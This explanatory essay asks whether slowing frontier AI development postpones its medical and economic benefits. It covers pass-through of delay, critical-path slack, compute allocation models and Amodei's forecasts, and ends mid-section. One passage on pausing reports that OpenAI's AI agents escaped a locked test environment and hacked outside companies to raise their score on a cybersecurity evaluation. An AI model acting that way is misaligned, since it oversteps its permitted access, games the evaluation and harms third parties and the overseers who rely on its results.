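# Does faster frontier AI development bring its promised benefits sooner?

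## The claim that slower AI development postpones its benefits

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since at least 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed slowing the work of developing more capable ones because of its dangers, which include losing control of AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In 2026, some of the companies' chief executives came to support a version of this idea. A common objection is that AI may bring cures, scientific discoveries and faster economic growth, so each month of delay in the technology postpones those benefits by a month.

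Whether slower AI development postpones its benefits is a separate question from how dangerous AI is. Someone may think that the dangers are grave and that the loss from delay would also be large. The size of that loss depends on what happens between when a model gains an ability and when someone benefits from it.

### Training, release and use

Developers train a frontier model by feeding a neural network a vast body of text and other data, having it practice tasks, and adjusting billions of internal numbers until its answers are good. This takes weeks or months in data centers full of specialized chips. When training ends, the model has its abilities, but hardly anyone can use them. The company then tests the model, adds safeguards against misuse, and releases it, sometimes to a few customers before the public. After release, a hospital or laboratory still has to find work for the model,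 connect it to its records or instruments, and build a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions.

A delayed release can postpone benefits without delaying capability, as events in June 2026 showed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which gave the public a model of the company's powerful Mythos class with strong safeguards, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #172*. The computer scientist Emma Pierson described what followed in the Atlantic essay *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (2026). Anthropic feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it at first blocked most basic questions about biology, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models before it. A couple of days later, the US government forbade foreign nationals to use it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. Anyone who wanted its help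 had to wait, but the frontier had not moved back, since the trained model still existed. Halting training has nearly the opposite effect, because new abilities stop arriving while everyone keeps the models they have.

Developers are often the first to use their new models, including for research on the next ones. People in the field call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for such research. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) and scorns how short the wait is.

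### Pausing and pacing

A pause is a halt to the development of more capable models. OpenAI paused its own model training in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the breach forced the pause. One company's pause does not necessarily hold back the frontier, because its rivals can continue.

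Pacing means continuing to develop more capable models, but at less than full speed, while existing models stay in use. Amodei called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and said explicitly that it does not mean an end to model training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. By contrast, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. Häggström likewise compares pacing to driving a little slower through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car.

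How a measure to slow AI affects the benefits depends on the frontier delay it causes, meaning how much later a given level of AI capability arrives. This delay may be longer or shorter than the measure itself. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding. On this view, recent progress depends on heavy investment, investors are easily scared off, and without their money progress would come only from slow improvements in computer chips. A one-year pause might then set the frontier back by decades. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the researcher Katja Grace (2026) finds this hard to believe, because people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable. Neither offers a measurement. They disagree about how long the frontier delay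 would be, and settling that would still leave open how much later the benefits would reach patients and households.

Employees of the AI companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it appeared on July 28 with more than 1,200 signatures, and the number later reached 1,386. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that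 a slowdown would need, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

The signatories also say that realizing AI's potential may itself require "the option to buy time". In a personal comment, Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, predicts enormous benefits, from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos, and wants tools to pace the riskiest capabilities in particular. Slowing those capabilities might affect fewer of the benefits than slowing everything.

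### The case for speed, and its doubters

The claim is strongest in medicine. Amodei wrote that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits", and his urgency is partly personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. OpenAI argues more generally, in a paper on biomedical progress, that faster progress would save and prolong countless lives. Tristan Harris, a critic of the AI race, sums up the accelerationists' case in a Center for Humane Technology podcast as an "invisible graveyard" of people whom faster development might have saved. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If a complete cure depended only on a more capable model, each month of delay would mean around 800,000 more deaths.

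A moral version of the argument arose in debate over a 2026 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom modeled when to launch superintelligent AI. Its defenders hold that a pause would gravely harm billions of people now alive by delaying medicine that advanced AI could otherwise speed up. They compare a government that forces companies to stop with someone who holds a surgeon at gunpoint while the patient dies. Opponents answer that the disease kills the patient, and that failing to bring a cure sooner is different from inflicting an injury. The distinction may not matter much to the patient, but both sides assume that a pause would delay the cure considerably, and whether it would depends partly on how laboratories and hospitals work.

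Amodei's position is more moderate than the phrase about depriving humanity suggests. He was writing about not building AI at all, and in the same sentence he called building it too fast "reckless". Someone can believe that AI's benefits will be enormous and that delay is harmful without believing that slowing development by a month always postpones the benefits by a month.

Pierson hoped that OpenAI's GPT-6 would disappoint, although she has more reason than most to want fast AI development. She carries a mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer by age 40 to one in four. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed the disease at 45, and surgeons removed Pierson's ovaries a few weeks before she wrote. She recalls that Amodei, once her mentor, predicted in 2024 that superhuman AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer mortality by 95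 percent.

Part of Pierson's reason is that she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon. She argues that AI does best where it can generate endless data, experiment freely and see exactly what happened, as in chess and, to a large extent, mathematics and coding. Cancer data are finite and come from experiments and clinical trials, which cannot run as fast as a computer, and researchers are not allowed to experiment freely on patients. She adds that most of the AI experts in a survey she advised expect slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do. Her other reason is that she thinks the wider effects of more powerful AI are coming too fast for anyone to make sure they are good, though she would cheer it on if a cure for cancer were its only result. So she doubts that she would lose much from a delay, and would accept the loss if she did. Grace argues only that the loss is worth accepting,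 calling the stakes of regulating AI too much minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little.

### Four premises

Stated exactly, the one-for-one claim is that pass-through equals 1, where pass-through is the share of a frontier delay that reappears as delay in a benefit. A pass-through of 0 would mean that the benefit arrives on the same day regardless. To get to 1, the argument needs four premises:

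1. The benefit needs an AI capability that does not exist yet.
2. Nothing else would have held the benefit up in the meantime.
3. The steps after the capability take as long whenever they start.
4. Slowing the frontier frees nothing that would bring benefits sooner by another route.

A hypothetical drug shows how the four premises work together. Suppose an AI model able to find the drug arrives in January 2028. Testing it in people then takes seven and a half years, roughly the average that OpenAI gives for clinical trials, and patients get the drug in July 2035. If the model arrives a year later and all four premises are true, patients get the drug in July 2036, and the deaths of those who were waiting for it in that extra year count as harm from the delay.

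If a model already in use could have found the drug, however, patients lose nothing when frontier development is delayed, whether by one year or five. Pierson thinks this is true of much of medicine. She points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which has yet to transform drug development, and to programs that match or beat radiologists at many kinds of image analysis. The Argument, a magazine, points out that when DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, says AlphaFold will one day cure cancer, he means tools for protein prediction and drug discovery, which work differently from the usual chatbots. Delaying general frontier models might not affect these specialized tools, or it might hold them back if their makers rely on frontier models for code and ideas.

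The benefits of a new AI capability may also be delayed by something other than AI. If the trial of the invented drug depends on a tissue collection that will not be ready before January 2029, the trial will start no sooner if the model comes in 2028, and no later if the model is a year late. The physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues in the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives limit cancer cures more than a shortage of intelligence does. Altman has suggested the opposite, writing that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, about what ten large nuclear reactors supply, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer. Transformer, a news site on AI, quotes that remark beside a more recent one by Amodei, who admitted that AI companies, including his own, have not yet delivered on their big promises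 to benefit the world. His admission is consistent with either view, since the models may still be too weak, or they may already be strong enough but limited by something else.

The figure of seven and a half years is an average of current practice, which changes. If regulators and hospitals spent the extra year learning to run trials six months faster, patients would lose six months instead of twelve. But pass-through can also exceed 1. According to OpenAI, the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years, so a project that starts a year late may struggle to pay for its trials and finish more than a year late.

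Frontier development uses scarce money, chips and skilled people that other work then can't use. Some critics of the race argue that a pause confined to AI that improves AI would push these resources toward biology and materials science. If a specialized biology model then found the hypothetical drug in July 2027, patients would have it in January 2035, half a year earlier than with no slowdown. This gain depends on the resources moving to biology. In the slump that wolajacy predicts, investors would more likely take their money out of AI altogether than move it to biology.

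If any one of the premises fails, delaying the frontier no longer postpones the benefits one-for-one, unless two failures cancel out, as when trials grow longer by exactly the time that another route saves. But with a pass-through of 0.8, a year's frontier delay would still make patients wait more than nine months longer.

### Benefits of different kinds

The premises may be true of one benefit and false of another, so "the benefits of AI" do not have a single pass-through. A theorem is the simplest case. Mathematics is among the fields where Pierson thinks AI is strong, because a program can try things freely and see whether they worked. Proving a theorem also doesn't require enrolling patients or opening a factory. If a proof is beyond today's models, a year's delay in the frontier may well delay the proof by close to a year, though any practical use of the theorem might be decades away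 in either case.

A cure requires many more steps, and it may not arrive on a single date. The Argument asks whether curing cancer means that the disease can never return, or that five-year survival among patients matches that of people without cancer. Earlier detection and a series of better drugs can gradually raise survival toward the second standard. Some of those steps may need a stronger model, while others may need only wider use of tools that hospitals could buy now.

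AI can often make a service cheaper without any new capability. If a program already reads scans as well as a radiologist, a clinic that still lacks it is waiting for something other than better AI, perhaps a budget, a connection to its records or a rule about who is liable for mistakes. Frontier development could still help the clinic if it made the software cheaper to run.

Applied to economic growth, the one-for-one claim means that a one-year delay in AI development would postpone the whole path of extra output due to AI by a year. The gain the economy would have had in 2035 would come in 2036, and so on for each later year. That extra output comes from thousands of separate products and services, from software that companies can adopt within days to power stations that take years to build. For the total to slip by a full year, the four premises would have to hold, at least on average,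 across all of them.

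## How much of a delay in capability reaches the benefit

In September 2026, Charlie_Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, asked how much of AI's benefit the world would lose per unit of time if frontier development stopped or slowed heavily, and had not seen a great analysis of the question. For a single benefit, a rough answer takes only three numbers. C is the date when a model with the necessary capability exists. R is the date when everything else the benefit needs is ready. L is the time from the later of those dates until people get the benefit. So

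benefit date = max(C, R) + L

where max picks the later date.

Suppose a future model could design a catalyst that makes fertilizer cheaper, and engineers need a pilot plant to test the catalyst. The model arrives at the start of 2028, the plant opens at the start of 2031, and scaling up takes another four years, so farmers get the cheaper fertilizer in 2035. If the model arrives a year late, the engineers wait two years for the plant instead of three, and farmers still get the cheaper fertilizer in 2035, so the pass-through is 0.

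If the plant instead opens in 2027, it stands idle until the model arrives in 2028, and farmers get the fertilizer in 2032. A one-year frontier delay moves that to 2033, so pass-through is 1. In this framework, claiming that nothing else would have held up the benefit means claiming that R comes no later than C.

### Serial and parallel lags

Many benefits reach people long after the discovery behind them, but a year's delay at the start can still make them arrive a full year later. If scaling up took ten years instead of four in the example with the early plant, farmers would get the fertilizer in 2038 without the frontier delay and in 2039 with it.

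Scaling up is a serial lag, meaning that it starts only once the capability exists. A serial lag of any length passes a delay on in full. Building the plant is a parallel lag, because the builders carry on whether or not the model exists yet. Only a parallel lag can absorb a frontier delay, and only if it ends after the capability arrives. The essay *Drugs currently in clinical trials will likely not be impacted by AI* puts the average length of clinical trials at 10.5 years, which is a good reason to expect AI-designed drugs to arrive late, but no reason to think that patients would lose less than a year if the design came a year late.

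In project management, slack is the time by which a task can slip without delaying the whole project. Tasks on the critical path have no slack, so if one finishes a week late, the project does too. Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, studied the schedules of 77 construction projects worth more than $10 billion in total. Larger projects had a smaller share of their tasks on the critical path. But the size of the critical path did not predict how widely delays spread, because tasks elsewhere overran their slack and held up the tasks that came after them. R is the date when the last input to an AI benefit is ready. If the benefit has many inputs, using the date of one well-known bottleneck as R is risky, because an input that nobody was watching may be ready later.

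In the example with the late plant, the model has three years of slack. A frontier delay of up to three years doesn't delay the benefit to farmers, and a five-year delay makes them wait two years longer, a pass-through of 0.4. Showing that a six-month slowdown wouldn't delay the benefit therefore doesn't show that a six-year one would barely delay it. Repeated delays also use up the slack. If a government renewed a one-year pause every January because the last one hadn't delayed the benefit, the first three pauses would have no effect on farmers, and the fourth would make them wait an extra year.

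The same arithmetic limits how much faster development can help. If the plant will be ready in 2027 and the model is due in 2028, getting the model a year early brings the fertilizer forward by a year. Getting the model three years early also brings the fertilizer forward by only a year, because the plant won't be ready before 2027. *Sensitivity Analysis of Arc Criticalities in Stochastic Activity Networks* (Wan and Fu, 2020) gives an example of a project with five tasks, one of which determines the project's length only if it takes at least 24 units of time. Cutting that task from 25 units to 24 shortens the project from 32 to 31, but cutting it further saves no more time. In the date model, speeding up development by a year never brings the benefit forward by more than a year's delay would push it back, and may bring it forward by much less.

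### Uncertain dates

Usually nobody knows C or R. Suppose the model will arrive in 2028, but the plant is equally likely to open in 2026, 2027, 2029, 2030 or 2031. In two of the five cases, farmers are waiting for the model, so a short frontier delay postpones their benefit by its full length. In the other three, the delay has no effect on them. The expected pass-through is 0.4, the probability that capability is the binding constraint (the input that currently sets the date).

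This holds generally for small delays. Wan and Fu call the probability that a task lies on the critical path its criticality. The same mathematics is used to study how people choose between options such as the car and the train. If one option gets slightly better, the expected value of the best option rises by that improvement times the probability that the option is the best one. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (Lin, Yin and Liu, 2026) traces this result to work from the 1970s. The same result applies to dates, with the latest date in place of the best option.

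A pass-through of 0.4 does not mean that a year's delay will cost farmers about five months. It will cost them a year or nothing, and 0.4 expresses how unsure the forecaster is about which. Longer delays outlast the slack in more of the possible cases, so the expected pass-through rises with the length of the delay:

| Frontier delay | Delay in benefit if the plant opens in 2031 | Expected delay in benefit if the opening date is uncertain |
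| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0 | 0.4 years |
| 3 years | 0 | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 2 years | 3.8 years |
| 10 years | 7 years | 8.8 years |

### When the later steps change length

So far we have treated L as the same whenever it starts, but it may be shorter if it starts later. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked this out for astronomers with big calculations to run. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A calculation that would take 41.2 months on today's machine finishes about three months sooner if its owner waits a year, buys a faster machine and runs it for 26 months. A calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machine finishes soonest if it starts at once.

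If capability is the binding constraint and each year of frontier delay shortens the later steps by s years, pass-through is 1 − s. In the computing example, s is above 1, so starting later brings the result sooner. But being able to start early did no harm to an owner who had done this calculation, because they could have chosen to wait.

The reason L shrinks also matters. Amodei guessed in an interview that clinical trials might take only one year once AI gets better at designing drugs. Teslo objects in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier. If Amodei is right, slowing the frontier would also postpone the faster trials, so they would not offset any of the delay. Part of the delay would be offset only if L shrank for a reason other than better AI, such as a change in regulators' procedures.

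A frontier delay can also lengthen the later steps. If a research team breaks up while it waits for a model, and rebuilding it takes three months, a one-year frontier delay holds up the benefit by fifteen months, a pass-through of 1.25. An industry with compounding growth is only a year behind if it halts for a year and resumes where it stopped, but it falls further behind if it shrinks during the halt. For example, an industry that normally grows by 20 percent a year and loses a sixth of its size during the halt needs another year to regain its earlier size, so it ends up two years behind.

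Fixed deadlines make the loss less predictable, but not larger on average. Suppose a funder accepts proposals every three years. If a team's model arrives a month late, the team has a 1 in 36 chance of missing a deadline as a result, and would then wait 36 months for the next one. Averaged over all the dates the model might have arrived, a one-month delay in the model still delays the team by one month.

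### Benefits that spread gradually

Few benefits reach everyone on the same day. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord plots the value of human life and civilization as a curve over time and measures the effect of a change as the area between the old curve and the new one. The same method works for the spread of a single treatment.

Suppose a treatment saves 100,000 lives a year once everyone who needs it gets it, and its use grows steadily from nothing to that level over ten years. If the whole growth curve starts a year late, the treatment saves 10,000 fewer lives a year for most of the climb, and the gap adds up to 100,000 lives over eleven years. If the climb took twenty years, the gap would be 5,000 lives a year for about twice as long, with the same total. In Ord's general formula too, the loss from a small shift depends on how high the curve is at its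 start and end, and hardly at all on its shape in between. So slow diffusion, meaning slow spread from first availability to widespread use, doesn't by itself reduce the loss from a frontier delay any more than a long serial lag does.

The spread of a treatment can absorb most of the delay if it depends on something with its own timetable. Suppose the treatment needs special clinics, and that from 2028 countries are building them anyway, with each year's building adding enough capacity to save another 10,000 lives a year. If the treatment comes in 2029 instead of 2028, doctors can immediately use every clinic built in the meantime, so the number of lives saved per year is at once what it would have been without the delay. The loss is 5,000 lives, compared with 100,000 if all the benefits had shifted by a full year. Pass-through, the first loss divided by the second, is 0.05.

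Ord also distinguishes a delay, which shifts the curve to the right, from a slow-down, which stretches it. The difference is large over decades. If an economy growing by 4 percent a year stands still for one year and then resumes, it stays one year behind where it would have been. If its growth instead falls permanently to 3 percent, it is less than a year behind for the first four years, but about two and a half years behind after ten and more than seven after thirty.

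If the economy in this example returned to 4 percent growth after five years of pacing, it would stay about a year and a quarter behind and fall no further back, although the slowdown may look permanent while it lasts. Ord similarly argues that if a lasting acceleration would have happened eventually anyway, bringing it about early only moves progress forward by a fixed amount. Mistaking a temporary slowdown for a permanently lower growth rate therefore overstates the loss, and the reverse mistake understates it.

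### From slower research to later capability

A policy rarely sets a frontier delay directly. It might instead limit the share of a company's chips used to build more capable models. A lab that does half as much of this research does not take twice as long to reach the same capability. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) derives how much longer it takes.

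Gan's model follows a lab from an AI that can automate software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts across the board. An index of capability, F, runs from 0 at the first of these to 1 at the second. The lab has an amount of computing power K and puts a share x of it into capability research. Its speed is

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here φ(F) is how productive research is with help from a model of capability F, and ε is how strongly research speed responds to computing power. With ε = 1/2, the lab needs four times the computing power to do research twice as fast.

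Dividing both sides by φ(F) and adding up from start to finish gives a fixed amount of research on the left, the same for a fast lab and a slow one. On the right is the research capacity the lab has accumulated along the way. If computing power grows exponentially at rate g, capacity grows at rate γ = εg, and what the lab has accumulated by month T is proportional to x^ε × (e^(γT) − 1). A lab at full speed, with share x₀, finishes in month T₀. A slower lab finishes when it has accumulated the same total:

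e^(γT) − 1 = (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

In Gan's main scenario, a lab at full speed uses half its computing power for capability research and finishes in 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months and ε is 1/2, so research capacity doubles every 12 months and e^(γT) becomes 2^(T/12). At full speed, the right-hand bracket is 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83. Cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent multiplies this by √2, to about 2.59, so 2^(T/12) must reach 3.59. That takes 22.1 months, so halving the research share delays the frontier by 4.1 months.

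Diminishing returns and growth in computing power keep the delay this short. Gan (2026) calculates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that, because of diminishing returns, half the computing power still gives about 70 percent of the speed, and that this alone would cut the delay from 18 months to 7.5. The rest of the reduction comes from growth in computing power, because a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

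Larger changes in the research share follow the same pattern. In the scenario, it takes a cut from 50 to 7.7 percent to delay the lab's finish by a year. Raising the share from 50 to 95 percent, which leaves nothing for customers, brings the finish forward by only 3.4 months.

Under the same equation, the delay from a complete halt depends heavily on when the halt begins. If the lab stops capability research for the first 12 months while new chips keep arriving, then resumes with half of its much larger stock, it finishes 5.2 months late. If the same halt begins in month 17, the lab finishes about 11.5 months late, because too little research remains for the extra chips to make up the time. The early halt delays early capabilities by more than it delays the finish. A capability that would have come in month 6 comes in month 15, so someone whose cure depends on it waits nine months longer,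 even though the most advanced models are only about five months late.

Instead of catching up, the lab could use its extra chips for safety research or to serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows that a lab starting a year late can repeat the full-speed schedule, exactly a year behind, with one eighth of its computing power instead of half. The frontier delay after a halt therefore depends partly on what the lab does when the halt ends.

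These figures describe a scenario, not measurements. The 18 months comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes both ε and the growth of computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing did double about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but Gan calls that a fast case. If computing power doubled only once a year, the same formula would put the delay from halving research at 5.4 months instead of 4.1.

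The assumption I would most expect to fail over a longer period is that chips keep arriving whatever the lab does.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies may sharply reduce their investment if it fails to bring in revenue, and that growth in computing power would then slow substantially. Gan accepts that a lab with no use for its spare chips would eventually build less, but points out that companies commit to most of their computing power years in advance. The assumption that computing power keeps growing during a slowdown is therefore reasonable if the slowdown lasts a year or two, but doubtful if it lasts ten. If the stock of chips did not grow during a 12-month halt, the frontier would be delayed by the full 12 months.

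A halt might also last longer than intended. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* reports Bostrom's warning that a pause could lead to permanently giving up the benefits of superintelligence. That would be an endless delay in capability rather than a high pass-through.

Multiplying the two results gives the expected delay in a benefit from a cut in research effort. Suppose every leading lab halves its capability research, which delays the frontier by 4.1 months, and the probability that capability is the binding constraint on some benefit is 0.4. The expected delay in that benefit is then about seven weeks. If a proposal already states its frontier delay, say six months, only the pass-through applies. The stated delay already accounts for growth in computing power, so counting that growth again would understate the delay in the benefit.

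### Institutions that wait to see the capability

The date model treats R as fixed, but for some inputs it isn't. Suppose hospitals need five years to train staff and rewrite their rules for a new kind of AI tool, due in 2028. If they begin in 2026, they are ready in 2031, and the tool could arrive up to three years late without delaying the benefit to patients. If they begin only when they see the tool work, they are ready in 2033, and a one-year frontier delay makes that 2034. Waiting turns the preparation into a serial lag, which raises pass-through from 0 to 1.

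The two cases are hard to tell apart because neither group of hospitals is ready on the day the tool arrives. An observer could call hospitals the bottleneck in both. To predict the effect of a frontier delay, the observer would need to know when the hospitals started preparing and what made them start.

Gan cites economic models of both kinds of learning. In work by Acemoglu and Lensman, society learns about a technology's risks over time, which makes gradual adoption sensible. In work by Gans, people learn by adopting the technology, which generally favors faster adoption. Hospitals can keep learning during a frontier delay if they learn simply as time passes, but if they learn only by using the new tool, they can't start until it exists.

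Experience with weaker models is an intermediate case. Hospitals might complete two of their five years of preparation with the tools they already have, and patients would then benefit two years sooner. That alone doesn't lower pass-through, because the remaining three years still start when the new tool arrives. Pass-through falls only if hospitals use the extra time from a delay to prepare further. If a one-year frontier delay let them finish six more months of the work with existing tools, patients would benefit six months later instead of a full year later.

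Organizations may also start preparing for a tool before it arrives, so the effect of a delay can depend on when they learn of it. Suppose a hospital needs five years to prepare and starts two years before it expects the tool. If it expects the tool in 2028, it starts in 2026 and is ready in 2031. If it hears of a one-year delay before it starts, it may postpone its preparation by a year, and its patients would then benefit a year later. If it first hears of the delay in 2027, it is already preparing and is still ready in 2031, so its patients lose no time.

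## Marginal returns to intelligence and the inputs that limit them

The date model combines everything a benefit needs besides AI into a single date, R. To guess R for a real benefit, a forecaster has to know what these other inputs are and how much a better model can achieve while they are scarce. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) suggested a way to think about this, starting with the example of an air force.

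The marginal returns to intelligence are the extra results that come from adding intelligence while the other inputs stay fixed. Those other inputs, such as laboratories, data, staff or legal approval, are called complementary inputs because AI needs them to produce a result. Similarly, an air force needs both planes and pilots. If it has run out of planes, hiring another pilot doesn't let it fly more, so the marginal return to pilots is zero. Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon.

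### Limits on a country of geniuses

The question is about what Amodei calls powerful AI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can do anything a person working remotely can do with a computer, and it can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The chips that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate problems or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he repeated the definition unchanged in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

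He expects such a system's effect to fall between two extremes and to vary from task to task. He rejects the prediction that it would solve every scientific and engineering problem almost at once, and also the prediction that it would add very little because data and social obstacles already determine how fast progress happens. He lists five factors that could limit what intelligence achieves.

The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals don't develop faster when a more intelligent scientist studies them, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Building hardware and dealing with people involve similar delays. A project such as curing cancer may therefore take some minimum time, however much intelligence is applied to it. Physical laws set stricter limits. Nothing travels faster than light, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square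 centimeter before it becomes unreliable, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Sometimes a lack of data limits what intelligence can achieve. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might not do much better, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. Other problems are so complex that more intelligence hardly helps. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly further ahead.

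People impose limits too, through laws, habits and the behavior of governments. Amodei argues that nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators work well technically but have had less effect than they could have because of regulation or misplaced fears. He adds that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people to get past such obstacles.

Most of these limits are firmer in the short run than in the long run. Physicists with a superintelligent colleague would still lack data this year, but the colleague could help them build a bigger accelerator. Biologists might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now takes experiments on live animals. AI could also help improve the rules for clinical trials. Amodei expects the other inputs to limit intelligence heavily at first, then less and less as AI helps find ways around them, though never around physical laws.

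He applies this reasoning to AI research as well. In a footnote he writes that powerful AI will probably help create even more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people might imagine, because other inputs will limit what the smarter systems can do. If so, a year's delay in going from powerful AI to its successors would set science back less than a year's delay in reaching powerful AI.

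### A century of biology in a decade

The prediction Pierson recalled, of a century of progress in a decade, comes from this framework. Amodei himself predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, and his argument starts from how biologists made their most important discoveries.

Many of these were tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CRISPR, which edits genes. He estimates that researchers make perhaps one such discovery a year and credits these discoveries with more than half of all progress in biology. He expects that if researchers made them ten times as often, most of the remaining progress in biology and medicine would follow.

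He gives several reasons to think more talent would bring more of these discoveries. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than random search. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes in general. Successful projects were often small or began as afterthoughts, so a huge budget was probably not what they needed most. Many of the discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so copies of an AI could pursue many at once.

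At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei's estimate assumes an AI that can work as a virtual biologist, designing experiments, directing laboratory robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods as well as analyzing data. It also relies on the much faster clinical trials that he expects.

He doubts a hundredfold speedup because some discoveries need earlier ones and experiments take time. A treatment might need eight rounds of animal experiments, each lasting three months and building on the one before. With enough animals, a million copies of the AI could develop a million such treatments in parallel, but each would still take two years. So he finds 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years easier to believe than 100 years of progress in one.

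Amodei calls the tenfold figure a guess, and the historical examples behind it are selective. A list of breakthroughs leaves out the problems that clever people failed to solve for lack of data. The 25-year wait for CRISPR also doesn't show how much of the delay came from lacking an idea and how much from lacking other tools. The examples do support the narrower claim that some valuable discoveries were within reach for years before anyone made them. Amodei is less confident that AI can speed up economic development in poor countries, where people impose more of the constraints.

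### What the estimate implies about delay

The essay doesn't estimate how much would be lost if powerful AI were delayed, so any estimate has to be inferred from its numbers. The five to ten years start when powerful AI arrives, so the time needed for experiments comes after any delay and doesn't reduce the loss from it.

In the date model, a benefit can't arrive without the new capability, but Amodei describes progress that people would eventually make without AI, but much more slowly. Suppose that at the start of 2028 a cure is 100 years of ordinary research away, and powerful AI arrives and makes research ten times faster. The cure then comes at the start of 2038. If the AI arrives a year late, biologists make one year of ordinary progress in the meantime, and the remaining 99 years' worth takes 9.9 years. The cure comes 0.9 years late, so pass-through is 0.9.

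If AI makes research m times faster, a short delay has a pass-through of 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for a doubling of speed and 0.99 for a hundredfold increase. If existing models have already doubled the speed of research, biologists make two years' progress at the pre-AI pace during a one-year wait. Delaying a new model that would raise the speed to ten times the pre-AI pace then has a pass-through of 0.8. On Amodei's numbers, the one-for-one claim is therefore nearly right for biology as a whole.

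This would be less accurate if work already under way sets the pace. The outside world's speed can cause a serial lag, which starts only after the AI's work, as in an experiment that an AI designs. It can also cause a parallel lag, which is already running, as in a study that has followed patients since 2020 and will report in 2035. Knowing which of the five factors limits a benefit is therefore not enough to determine its pass-through.

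### A production function with a ceiling

Economists can put numbers on the planes and pilots with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. A common choice is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. For physical inputs P and intelligence I, it is

Y = [a × P^ρ + (1 − a) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output and a is the weight on physical inputs. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If intelligence becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical inputs, firms raise the ratio of intelligence to physical inputs by about σ percent. When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and when it is above 1, substitutes.

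With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/P + 1/I)

If intelligence and physical inputs are both 1, output is 1. With physical inputs held at 1, raising intelligence to 10 raises output to about 1.82, and raising it to 100 gives about 1.98. Output never exceeds 2, however large I becomes, because 1/I can't fall below zero. The first 9 extra units of intelligence add 0.82, and the next 90 add only 0.16. Physical inputs become more valuable as intelligence rises. Doubling them raises output by a third when intelligence is 1, but by 98 percent when intelligence is 100.

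The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights and physical inputs fixed at 1, the formula gives:

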